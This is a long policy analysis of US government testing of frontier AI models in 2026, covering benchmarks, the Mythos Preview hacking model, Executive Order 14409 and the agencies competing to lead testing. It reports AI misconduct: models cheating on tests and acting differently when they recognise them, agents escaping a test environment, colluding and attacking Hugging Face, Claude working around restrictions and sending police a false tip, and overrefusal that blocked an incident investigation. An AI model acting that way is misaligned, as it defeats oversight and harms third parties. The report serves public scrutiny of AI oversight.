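Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally right about 50 percent of the time, and the best reached about 67 percent. More worryingly, models often recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

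Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said it aimed partly to measure how much uplift a novice could get. DualChem can't measure that directly because it has no novice participants. A person who gets wrong answers half the time and can't tell which ones are wrong may make less progress than the score suggests, while someone with enough training to spot the errors may make more. The benchmark is better evidence of which models need stronger safeguards than of how much a novice could do with them.

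Scale and the Center announced their partnership in February 2025, 20 months before this first benchmark appeared. Max Fenkell, Scale's policy chief, said the company could repeat the work in any field the government cared about. Scale's business is building testing systems, so it has a commercial interest in the government wanting more of them. But Fenkell also said the government had to analyze the results and make the policy decisions itself, for which it needs its own chemists.

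### What these tests cannot show

Weak elicitation can produce a low score. GLM-5.2, for example, would have scored low in mathematics without Z.ai's prompt. In hacking, the budget probably matters more, because an attacker who wants a particular target can keep paying for attempts long after a tester has stopped.

After the test, users can also improve a model by giving it better tools, and developers can train it further, as Z.ai did when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 in about two months. Anybody with enough computing power can train an open-weight model further, and the Center has no way of knowing how many people have done so. Its assessments describe a model on the day it was tested, with the software the Center gave it.

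High scores can also mislead when models cheat. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes violations of instructions in Irregular's tests, and UK AISI found cheating in all five frontier models it checked for it. A model may also recognize a test and behave differently. It might refuse harmful requests because it has learned what safety tests look like, then comply with a real user whose request looks ordinary. Testers can disguise their tests and read transcripts for signs that the model recognized them, but a model that hid this well would leave few signs.

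Simulations also leave out some conditions of a real attack. In July the Center and UK AISI had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model finished in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be between under 1 percent and about 45 percent. The network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the result applies best to small, poorly protected companies.

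The largest gap is in what the Center publishes about American models. A company may use its strongest model for months to write code or do research before offering it to customers, and a test just before release comes too late to catch any danger during those months. If Halden's engineers had used their water-pump model internally since the previous autumn, a thief or a careless employee could have caused the damage before the Center received a copy. The published comparisons with Chinese models don't cover this, because they mostly include models the public can use. The government's classified test of hacking ability may cover more, but outsiders can't see its results.

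### Results for agencies that buy AI

Federal agencies use AI models as well as oversee them, so the Center's tests have another use. The Center has signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government. NIST says the Center will support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try and use commercial AI models.

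A buyer needs different test results than the NSA does. An agency that wants an assistant to sort its email should care a lot about hijacking, since any stranger can send it a message, and very little about whether the model can attack Chrome. The Center already has hijacking tests. It could give the agency the hijacking rate for each model on offer, with margins of error, and rerun the tests on the kinds of documents the agency handles. The cost per completed task, which the Center measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro, would also be useful.

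Procurement also gives the government some leverage that the voluntary agreements lack, because agencies can decline to buy a model that the developer won't let the government test. This leverage applies only to products that companies want to sell to agencies, so it wouldn't have given the Center early access to Halden's model unless Halden wanted a federal contract.

Developers update their products after the sale, so a test result from the day of purchase will go out of date. NIST's AI 800-4 uses practitioner workshops and published research to review how organizations monitor AI systems after deployment and what makes this difficult. The practical minimum for an agency would be to record which version the Center tested and ask for a new test when the developer replaces it.

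## April to August 2026: a powerful hacking model and the move to the NSA

The Center's published tests mostly covered models that anyone could already use. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it would not release to the general public because the model was so good at breaking into software. Two months later Trump gave the NSA, not the Center, the authority to decide which models are dangerously good at hacking.

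### What Mythos could do

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and its hacking ability came from its skill at writing and reasoning about code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without catching the flaw.

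An attacker needs two separate skills: finding a flaw and working out how to exploit it. Mythos Preview could do both and rarely needed human help. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks to check Anthropic's claims and concluded that the model was a major advance in exploiting flaws.

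Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It did this so they could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations.

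UK AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack that Kimi K3 completed once in July. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It failed a simulated attack on an industrial site because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the test doesn't show whether it could attack equipment like Halden's water pumps.

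### What the government knew, and from whom

The government heard about the model from Anthropic, which briefed senior officials before the announcement on what Mythos Preview could do for attackers and defenders. The Miami Herald's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI* cites a company official who said those briefed included staff at CISA and the Center. No federal rule required these briefings. Biden's lapsed reporting rule would have covered the company's tests of the model's hacking ability if the model was above the training threshold.

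On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders together and urged them to use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Horizon reports that Bessent and Vice President JD Vance had also questioned the heads of major technology companies about the security of their models shortly before the release.

The agencies that needed the model took longer to get it. Two weeks after the announcement, the NSA was using Mythos Preview and the Center was reportedly testing it, but CISA, which defends civilian federal networks, had no access, according to Axios. Defense One (2026) reported that CISA had the model by June but no White House guidance on how to use it. That was about two months after JPMorganChase got access. In early July, CISA was scanning government code for flaws, according to Insurance Journal's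 *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

Anthropic itself briefed federal agencies' technology chiefs on 7 and 8 May and the House Homeland Security Committee later that month, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

Officials disagreed about how far to trust Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk. One told Axios that the government had to evaluate every model, but accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to win friends in government. Another said that every agency except the Defense Department wanted Anthropic's tools, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had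 arranged to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Later that month the White House was seeking Mythos for federal agencies while resisting wider access for others, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

UK AISI's results show that the model's hacking ability was real, though the suspicion was reasonable because an AI company can gain customers and influence from alarm about hacking. In April, the US government had no equivalent public assessment.

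### The May agreements

By then the Center was well placed to produce such assessments. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan.

Under the agreements, the Center can test models before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. The NSA or a weapons laboratory could therefore ask a model secret questions without negotiating its own access, which removes some of the duplication in the 2024 arrangement.

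By May the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. That is about two a month since its first agreements in August 2024. The total doesn't show how thorough the tests were, and the Center had published results for only a few models. By Stein and colleagues' estimates, expert red-teaming of two models a month would occupy 20 to 200 people. According to Gold's CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’*, the Center had about 30 employees and less than $15 million a year in August, so most of the evaluations were probably much lighter than expert red-teaming.

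The Center deleted its announcement a few days later at the White House's request. Gold's sources said the White House thought the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a way to test models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. The table follows the text the White House published.

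| Step | Who acts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified benchmark and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, in consultation with White House offices and NIST | Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Decide whether a model is covered | The NSA's director, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others at the Defense Department | The order contains no appeal procedure |
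| Ask whether a model under development is covered | The developer | Voluntary |
| Give the government access to a covered model | The developer | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model, with protection for the developer's secrets |
| Choose the trusted partners who get early access | The developer and the government together | The aim is to improve the security of critical infrastructure |

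NIST, the Center's parent agency, helps with the first step, but the NSA's director does not have to consult it about a decision. The Center does not appear in the order.

The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order also leaves "covered frontier model" undefined until the agencies set the threshold. The agencies have to choose between a fixed threshold, which more models will pass each year, and a rising one, which only the most capable will pass. James Sanders of CNAS noted that evaluators often keep their questions secret but routinely publish their methods and results. A classified process gives the government more freedom to move the threshold, and outsiders have to trust that it does so for good reasons.

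The order's 30-day period comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often described it as a period before public release, which may come months later. Some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it on 7 April, so the government would have needed the model in February or even earlier for a 30-day review. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered five would still be within the terms of the order.

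Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The NSA's director can therefore decide that a model is covered but cannot use that decision to block its release.

But the bar applies only to section 3, and the government has other powers. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that this happened before the new testing process could have begun. A company deciding whether to refuse a "voluntary" test has to consider these powers and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

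### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present, but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Fortune (2026).

David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, had spoken to Trump the night before. According to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, he argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary framework might one day become compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly objected to parts of the draft, while OpenAI supported it. PPC Land (2026) reports concerns that 90 days would disrupt product launches or keep companies from sharing models with allied countries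 so those countries could run their own safety tests. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to sign and wanted more government oversight.

Gizmodo published the full draft, and its section 3 is almost identical to section 3 of the version Trump signed. The draft already barred mandatory licensing and gave the decision to the NSA's director. The only important change was the number of days. Sacks dropped his opposition after that change, according to the Brennan Center.

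There is also a good security argument for the shorter period. While the government has a model to itself, the companies that could use it to repair their software have to wait. UK AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If that gap holds, a 90-day review could use up 43 to 75 percent of the defenders' head start, and a 30-day review 14 to 25 percent.

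But 30 days is short for a difficult test. Stein and colleagues estimate that one to three people can run standard benchmarks in a week, so the NSA should have time to decide whether a model is covered. Expert red-teaming alone takes a month, which leaves no time to agree on fixes and check them. A former federal official told CyberScoop (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*) that the administration wanted more robust tests than before. The official said companies had previously done "a lot of hand holding" and explained what they expected a model to do. A short review makes it harder for the government to test models without that help.

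### Halden's next model

Suppose Halden trains a successor to its water-pump model. It wants to give the new model to the pump manufacturers on 15 October 2026, so that they can look for flaws, and to release it to the public in December.

On 1 September Halden asks the government whether the model is covered, though asking is voluntary. The NSA runs the classified benchmark, and on 11 September its director decides that the model has passed the threshold. Officials may tell Halden the score, but they are unlikely to show it the tasks. If Halden suspects that a faulty task raised the score, it can complain, but the order gives it no formal way to challenge the decision.

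Halden gives the government access to the model on 15 September, 30 days before the manufacturers are due to get it. Government testers find that it takes control of a simulated pump in four of ten attempts, and they ask for stronger safeguards. Meanwhile, Halden proposes three manufacturers and a Canadian water company as trusted partners. Officials want to add 20 American utilities and leave out the Canadian company, and the order has no rule for who makes the final decision.

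On 14 October the testers ask for two more weeks. Halden may refuse and go ahead, because the 30 days are over and the review was voluntary, or it may agree because it hopes to sell to the Defense Department. The manufacturers then start fixing their software, but each utility also has to install the fixes. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS doubted that local utilities and rural hospitals could keep up, since many have barely adopted the security practices of a decade ago.

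In December Halden releases the model to everyone. The order does not require a second review at this point or a minimum time for repairs, so some pumps may still be vulnerable.

The government would also have learned nothing about the weeks before 1 September, when Halden's engineers may have been using the model for their own work. The framework covers only models a company plans to release to others. Sanders warned that this could encourage companies to keep more of their strongest models for internal use.

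### Would a hacking threshold catch a model dangerous in biology?

The benchmark measures only hacking. A general-purpose model that becomes very good at biology will often be good at hacking too, because both benefit from better reasoning, so the threshold might catch it by accident. Judging by the past two years, though, that could happen too late.

OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of experts on a test of virology troubleshooting in 2025. If the NSA set its secret threshold near the level of Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the order, the threshold would very probably have missed o3, because models at the time had only just begun to complete expert-level hacking tasks. A high score on written questions should lead to further tests, even though it does not prove that a model could help someone make a weapon.

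A dangerous specialized model could fall below the threshold. A system that designs proteins or DNA sequences may be unable to write code, so it would score zero on a hacking benchmark however dangerous its designs were. Biden's 2023 order addressed this by setting a separate, much lower threshold of training compute for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Even if a model meets the threshold, someone still has to test it on biology. Section 3 does not limit the government to hacking tests once it has access, so biologists from the national laboratories could use the same 30 days if the terms agreed to by Halden or another developer allowed it. However, the order does not make anyone responsible for arranging this.

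For now, filling this gap falls to the Center. Its agreements with developers allow it to run biological and chemical tests on any model they share, whether or not the NSA considers the model covered. Horizon notes that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, expects biology to have a "Mythos moment" soon, though many specialists doubt it. A second benchmark for biology would be the obvious precaution, and the government could build one before it is clear who is right.

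### The memorandum and the August framework

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on 5 June, also covers testing, but mainly of the AI that the military and intelligence agencies use themselves. Agencies must make sure that their systems are reliable, secure and controllable, and that no company can disable or substantially change one without the government's approval. Such testing would check whether a model keeps working when an enemy feeds it false data, for example, but not whether it could help a criminal hack a hospital.

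The memorandum's text, which the White House published, contains several instructions on testing:

- By 3 September, White House officials were to plan secure computing facilities and an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provided the money.
- By 3 October, the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director were to form partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology. These could include joint red-teaming exercises.
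- By the same date, the NSA and the director of national intelligence were to submit standard test methods to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, who would review them before any publication.

The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". The government can therefore keep testing a model from a company such as Anthropic even after ending its other contracts. Without such exceptions, a contract dispute could leave officials unable to examine one of the most capable models.

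In Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum moves from voluntary testing through NIST to testing inside the national security agencies, with assurance as a term of the contract. The change is smaller than he suggests, because Biden's 2024 memorandum had already given the NSA the classified hacking tests. But the contract terms do add something, because a military supplier that refuses a test may lose the sale.

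A White House official said the framework under Executive Order 14409 was ready by its August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it consists of voluntary cybersecurity assessments and that officials were discussing the next steps. The government did not publish the framework, and later in August people familiar with the matter told Gold that AI companies were still confused about which types of models the government would review. This lack of openness was also a practical problem, because a voluntary framework depends on developers coming forward, and a company that cannot tell whether its model might be covered may not think to ask.

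### Who should lead

The order put the NSA ahead of the Center but did not end the argument over which agency should test frontier models. In May, one participant had called the dispute between the Commerce Department and national security officials a "knife fight", according to *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku.

National security officials argued that the intelligence agencies should evaluate any model able to find and exploit security flaws by itself before it is released. The Office of the National Cyber Director wanted a large evaluation center under the director of national intelligence, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The NSA has some of the government's best hacking specialists, secure facilities, and intelligence about what foreign hackers can and cannot yet do.

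Commerce officials replied that companies would be less willing to cooperate with spy agencies, and that other countries would come to see American safety testing as a weapon. Daniel Remler of CNAS had a similar concern about allies that might buy American AI. He called it "a mystery" that the Center, given its experience, was not at least a co-lead. Officials who favored the Center also told Gold that no other agency had the right staff for the work, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate it.

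OpenAI took the same side. Its executive Chris Lehane welcomed the order but said the company would press Trump to give the evaluations to the Center, which already had "sophisticated testing" and a close relationship with developers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he worried companies would not know how much scrutiny to expect from the NSA. OpenAI also published a blueprint for federal rules on 2 June (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

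OpenAI's preference is evidence that developers trust the Center, and a voluntary system needs that trust. But a developer would naturally prefer a small office that depends on developers' goodwill to an intelligence agency with thousands of specialists. The claim about staffing is also hard to accept as stated, because although the Center's 30 people know how to test language models, the NSA has far more people who know how to break into computers.

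The stronger objection to the NSA is that it has its own interests. It breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence, so a flaw that a new model finds may be more useful to the agency if left unfixed. The order reduces this problem somewhat by putting the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that coordinates repairs, although the NSA helps set it up. The NSA also belongs to the Defense Department, which was in court with Anthropic while the NSA's director was gaining authority over Anthropic's models. If he decided that a Claude model was covered and a rival's similar model was not, outsiders could not check whether the scores justified the difference.

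The Energy Department's national laboratories are a third possibility. Kratsios suggested in 2025 that tests for weapons risks could be done there, and Horizon says the laboratories could plausibly take on some of the Center's work if the Center's role shrinks. They employ scientists in every field of weapons of mass destruction, run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. They would be the best choice for the biological tests that Executive Order 14409 leaves out, but the order gives the department no task, and the laboratories would still need someone to obtain the models from developers.

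These strengths are complementary, so the case for moving all testing to one of the three is weak. The NSA could test models' hacking ability with its secret benchmark, and the laboratories could test their knowledge of weapons. The Center could arrange access for both, run the unclassified tests and tell developers what to fix. That would be close to the division of labor in Biden's 2024 memorandum, which Trump rescinded three days after signing the order.

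## June to December 2026: secrecy, White House control and the incidents that tested the system

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that administration officials had directed the Center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The story relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, so outsiders don't know the exact wording of the instruction or whether it covered every kind of model.

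### What the Center published after June

Five months later the Associated Press overstated the pause when it reported, in the story ABC News carried, that the Center "has stopped publishing its research." NIST lists five publications by the Center after the pause began.

| Date (2026) | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese open-weight model |
| Late July | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI | Chinese open-weight model |
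| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Chinese open-weight model |
| 16 October | Practices for handling incidents, with the NSA and CISA | Guidance for developers |
| 24 November | Draft on measuring uplift | Guidance for testers |

Only the last of these five came out after the Associated Press story. All three assessments are of Chinese models. The most recent separate assessment of an American frontier model on NIST's list is the December 2024 joint report on OpenAI's o1.

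The two accounts are consistent if the pause applied only to reports on American models. In that case the instruction changed little, since the Center had already gone about 18 months without publishing one. The pause may instead have covered all reports at first, and officials may have lifted it for Chinese models within six weeks.

Some results for American models still reach the public because the Center uses those models for comparison. Its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, for example, included hacking scores for Mythos Preview. But hacking scores don't measure a model's knowledge of pathogens or whether it follows its operators' instructions.

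The reports on Chinese models may have become narrower too. In his August letter to Lutnick, Khanna cited press reports that the Center's latest evaluations left out propaganda and censorship, which its first DeepSeek report had covered. Under the Action Plan, the Center was to publish such findings "as appropriate", so the omission doesn't break any rule. It may also be unrelated to the June instruction, since the five fields in the DeepSeek V4 Pro report of 1 May did not include censorship either.

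### What members of Congress asked

The first complaint came from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican. On 26 June he wrote to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and to Kratsios, in a letter that the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released. He supported the NSA's new role but asked the White House to let the Center continue its work and, where possible, publish it. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the Center's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

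Democrats sent three more letters in August. In one, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the blocked reports, the directors' departures and the removal of the May page about testing agreements. In another, House Democrats asked the Speaker for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Representative Casar, 2026).

Five senators asked the most detailed questions in a letter of 3 August (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They wanted to know what standards the government uses to restrict a model, which agency decides, how a company can contest the decision, and whether independent experts can help with the benchmarks.

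The senators pointed to the Commerce Department's order in June that Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models worldwide. The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The two sides negotiated in private during the 18 days the controls were in force. The senators say the government did not disclose the security concern at the time, and that it was later described as a narrow jailbreak finding.

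If that description is right, the decision needs more explanation. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested for its 2025 trends report, so a jailbreak alone would not distinguish Anthropic's models from anyone else's. This one may have been worse, perhaps because of the ability it unlocked. Without a published finding, a rival developer couldn't tell whether its own model had the same problem.

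### The framework that only participants can read

The voluntary framework under the executive order raised the same difficulty. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete, but the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials went through it with companies at staff level, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft took part (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Three people familiar with the discussions said only participating companies would get the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

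On 10 September the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then a nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The government handed over 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, considered a very partial disclosure. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

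Secrecy keeps developers from training on the test tasks, and a foreign intelligence service might learn from a published threshold what American officials consider dangerous. Neither reason applies to the procedure, because Halden could learn how to submit its model, who would see it and how to contest a mistake without learning any test questions. Secrecy also does little to prevent gaming if officials share the details with the companies that have the most to gain from gaming the tests, although officials may withhold the threshold even from them.

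Organizations that don't build models bear a cost too. A water utility, for example, cannot find out how to become a trusted partner.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. He said they had signed a voluntary agreement under which they would in effect police themselves. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it.

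Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists among the members Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and Scott Kupor of OPM. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

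Nobody on either list comes from the Center, NIST or the Commerce Department. Clayton's appointment also strengthens the side that wanted the intelligence agencies to lead. His office would have overseen the evaluation center that White House officials proposed in May, and he now coordinates the whole government's AI policy. The Force's stated tasks, though, are to keep the United States ahead and to consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and companies. Trump's announcement did not give it any tests to run.

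Coordination could still help with the last of the four steps from a laboratory to a decision, because a worrying test result would reach the president through one person instead of eleven agencies. But someone has to produce that result first, and by November the administration had not said how it would check whether companies were keeping to their agreement.

### Reporting to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from retaliation, reported that the Center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the Center, but its statement mentioned the Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

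Critics fear that officials could soften or bury a finding to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy in the public interest. The informality makes this worry more serious, because a written order from the commerce secretary leaves a record that Congress can demand, while a phone call asking for a gentler summary may not. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that the Center has little legal protection because no statute sets out its main responsibilities.

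Others think that closeness to Trump could bring the Center more prominence and perhaps more money. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. The Center has also been far from the important decisions. Transformer, citing Politico, lists Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and several White House aides among those who discussed the response to Mythos in April. These officials may not read the work of a small office three levels down in the Commerce Department, even if it is excellent. UK AISI moved closer to the prime minister in the same year and has kept publishing.

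Both readings could be correct, since an office can gain influence while losing independence. The public evidence does not show that anyone has altered a finding, but it does show that officials limited publication in June, and by November there was no sign of the extra money. A larger budget and a published report on an American model that embarrassed its developer would help to settle the matter. If the Center got the larger budget but never published such a report, the critics would have the better explanation.

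### Outside assessors for the NSA's decisions

In a proposal that the Federation of American Scientists published on 9 October, Mingyan Liu tries to add an independent check without giving up secrecy. Liu objects that the NSA both helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no one outside can catch an error. The Treasury and CISA also help set the standard but don't decide which models meet it.

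Liu would bring in *federally funded research and development centers*. These are research organizations that work mainly for a government sponsor under long-term contracts. Four candidates are MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, a security center run by the nonprofit MITRE, and a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The process would work like this:

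1. The Defense Department designates qualified centers as assessors.
2. An assessor with secure facilities examines the evaluation from outside the agency that makes the decision.
3. Cleared federal officials still decide, much as agencies do when they authorize cloud computing services that an outside assessor has checked.

After consulting the NSA and CISA, NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. A utility could then see whether it qualified, and Halden and the government could use the criteria to settle their argument about the Canadian water company.

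Unlike most private evaluators, these centers do not depend on money from the developers they would assess, because their contracts restrict outside work. If Halden thought a faulty task had raised its score, an expert at one of the centers could examine the task, which Halden cannot see.

They are much less independent of the government. The Defense Department, the NSA's parent, would choose the assessors, and a center that relies on the Pentagon for most of its income has a reason not to embarrass it. The proposal would therefore protect better against technical mistakes than against political ones. Having the Energy Department or Congress choose some of the assessors would reduce the problem. The reviews would also take time. Liu considers the delay manageable because the centers already have staff, contracts and secure buildings, but a two-week review would use up nearly half of the 30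 days.

### Three incidents and who revealed them

All these arrangements assume that the government will hear about a danger. Between July and December three serious cases tested that assumption.

| Case | How it came to light | What the government had |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | OpenAI announced it; METR, an outside evaluator, investigated | No sign of advance warning from a government test |
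| Claude acts on real websites, some of them federal | Anthropic's own review, published 9 October | Philadelphia police had received a false tip without knowing its origin |
| Weaknesses in cryptography, announced 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic found them in their own tests | Both companies told the government before the public |

During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

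A review shortly before release would have come too late. The NSA's benchmark measures whether a model can hack, not whether it will hack without being told to. Lutnick had left such behavior off the Center's list of duties in 2025.

The victim also had trouble investigating the attack. According to the five senators, American models refused so many of its requests that it had to rely on a Chinese model. The government could have arranged in advance for victims and their investigators to use American models with fewer restrictions.

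**Claude on government websites.** Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by federal agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

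In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The city had the evidence from the day the tip arrived, but only Anthropic's records could show where it came from. A duty to notify the owner of an affected site within days would have shortened the delay, but better testing at the Center would not have.

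**The weaknesses in cryptography.** On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) named no algorithms and withheld the companies' methods. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

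On 2 December, before the announcement, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those newer standards. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

NIST's public response concerned different research. On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer standards. Three days later NIST (December 2026) said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed those results and remained confident in its standards. Outside cryptographers could read the same papers, and a panel of them reached a similar conclusion. For the unpublished weaknesses, the public has to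 rely on the companies and two governments.

This case shows the value of in-house expertise better than the other two. The NSA employs cryptographers who could judge what the companies told them, and owners of sensitive networks would listen to its advice. But it got the information because two companies chose to share it. The order's benchmark might not have revealed the danger, since a model could be excellent at the mathematics of breaking ciphers without being unusually good at attacking software.

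No government test revealed any of the three incidents. Outsiders can find such incidents when they are able to run the model themselves. In August, according to Khanna's letter, a researcher reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could have tested those companies' unreleased models this way.

### Asking companies to report

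In October the government set out how it wanted developers to prepare for and respond to such incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. These organizations should limit what agents can reach, monitor them, keep evidence, be able to shut them down, and secure the system before starting again. After an incident, they should coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies also encourage them to work with independent auditors.

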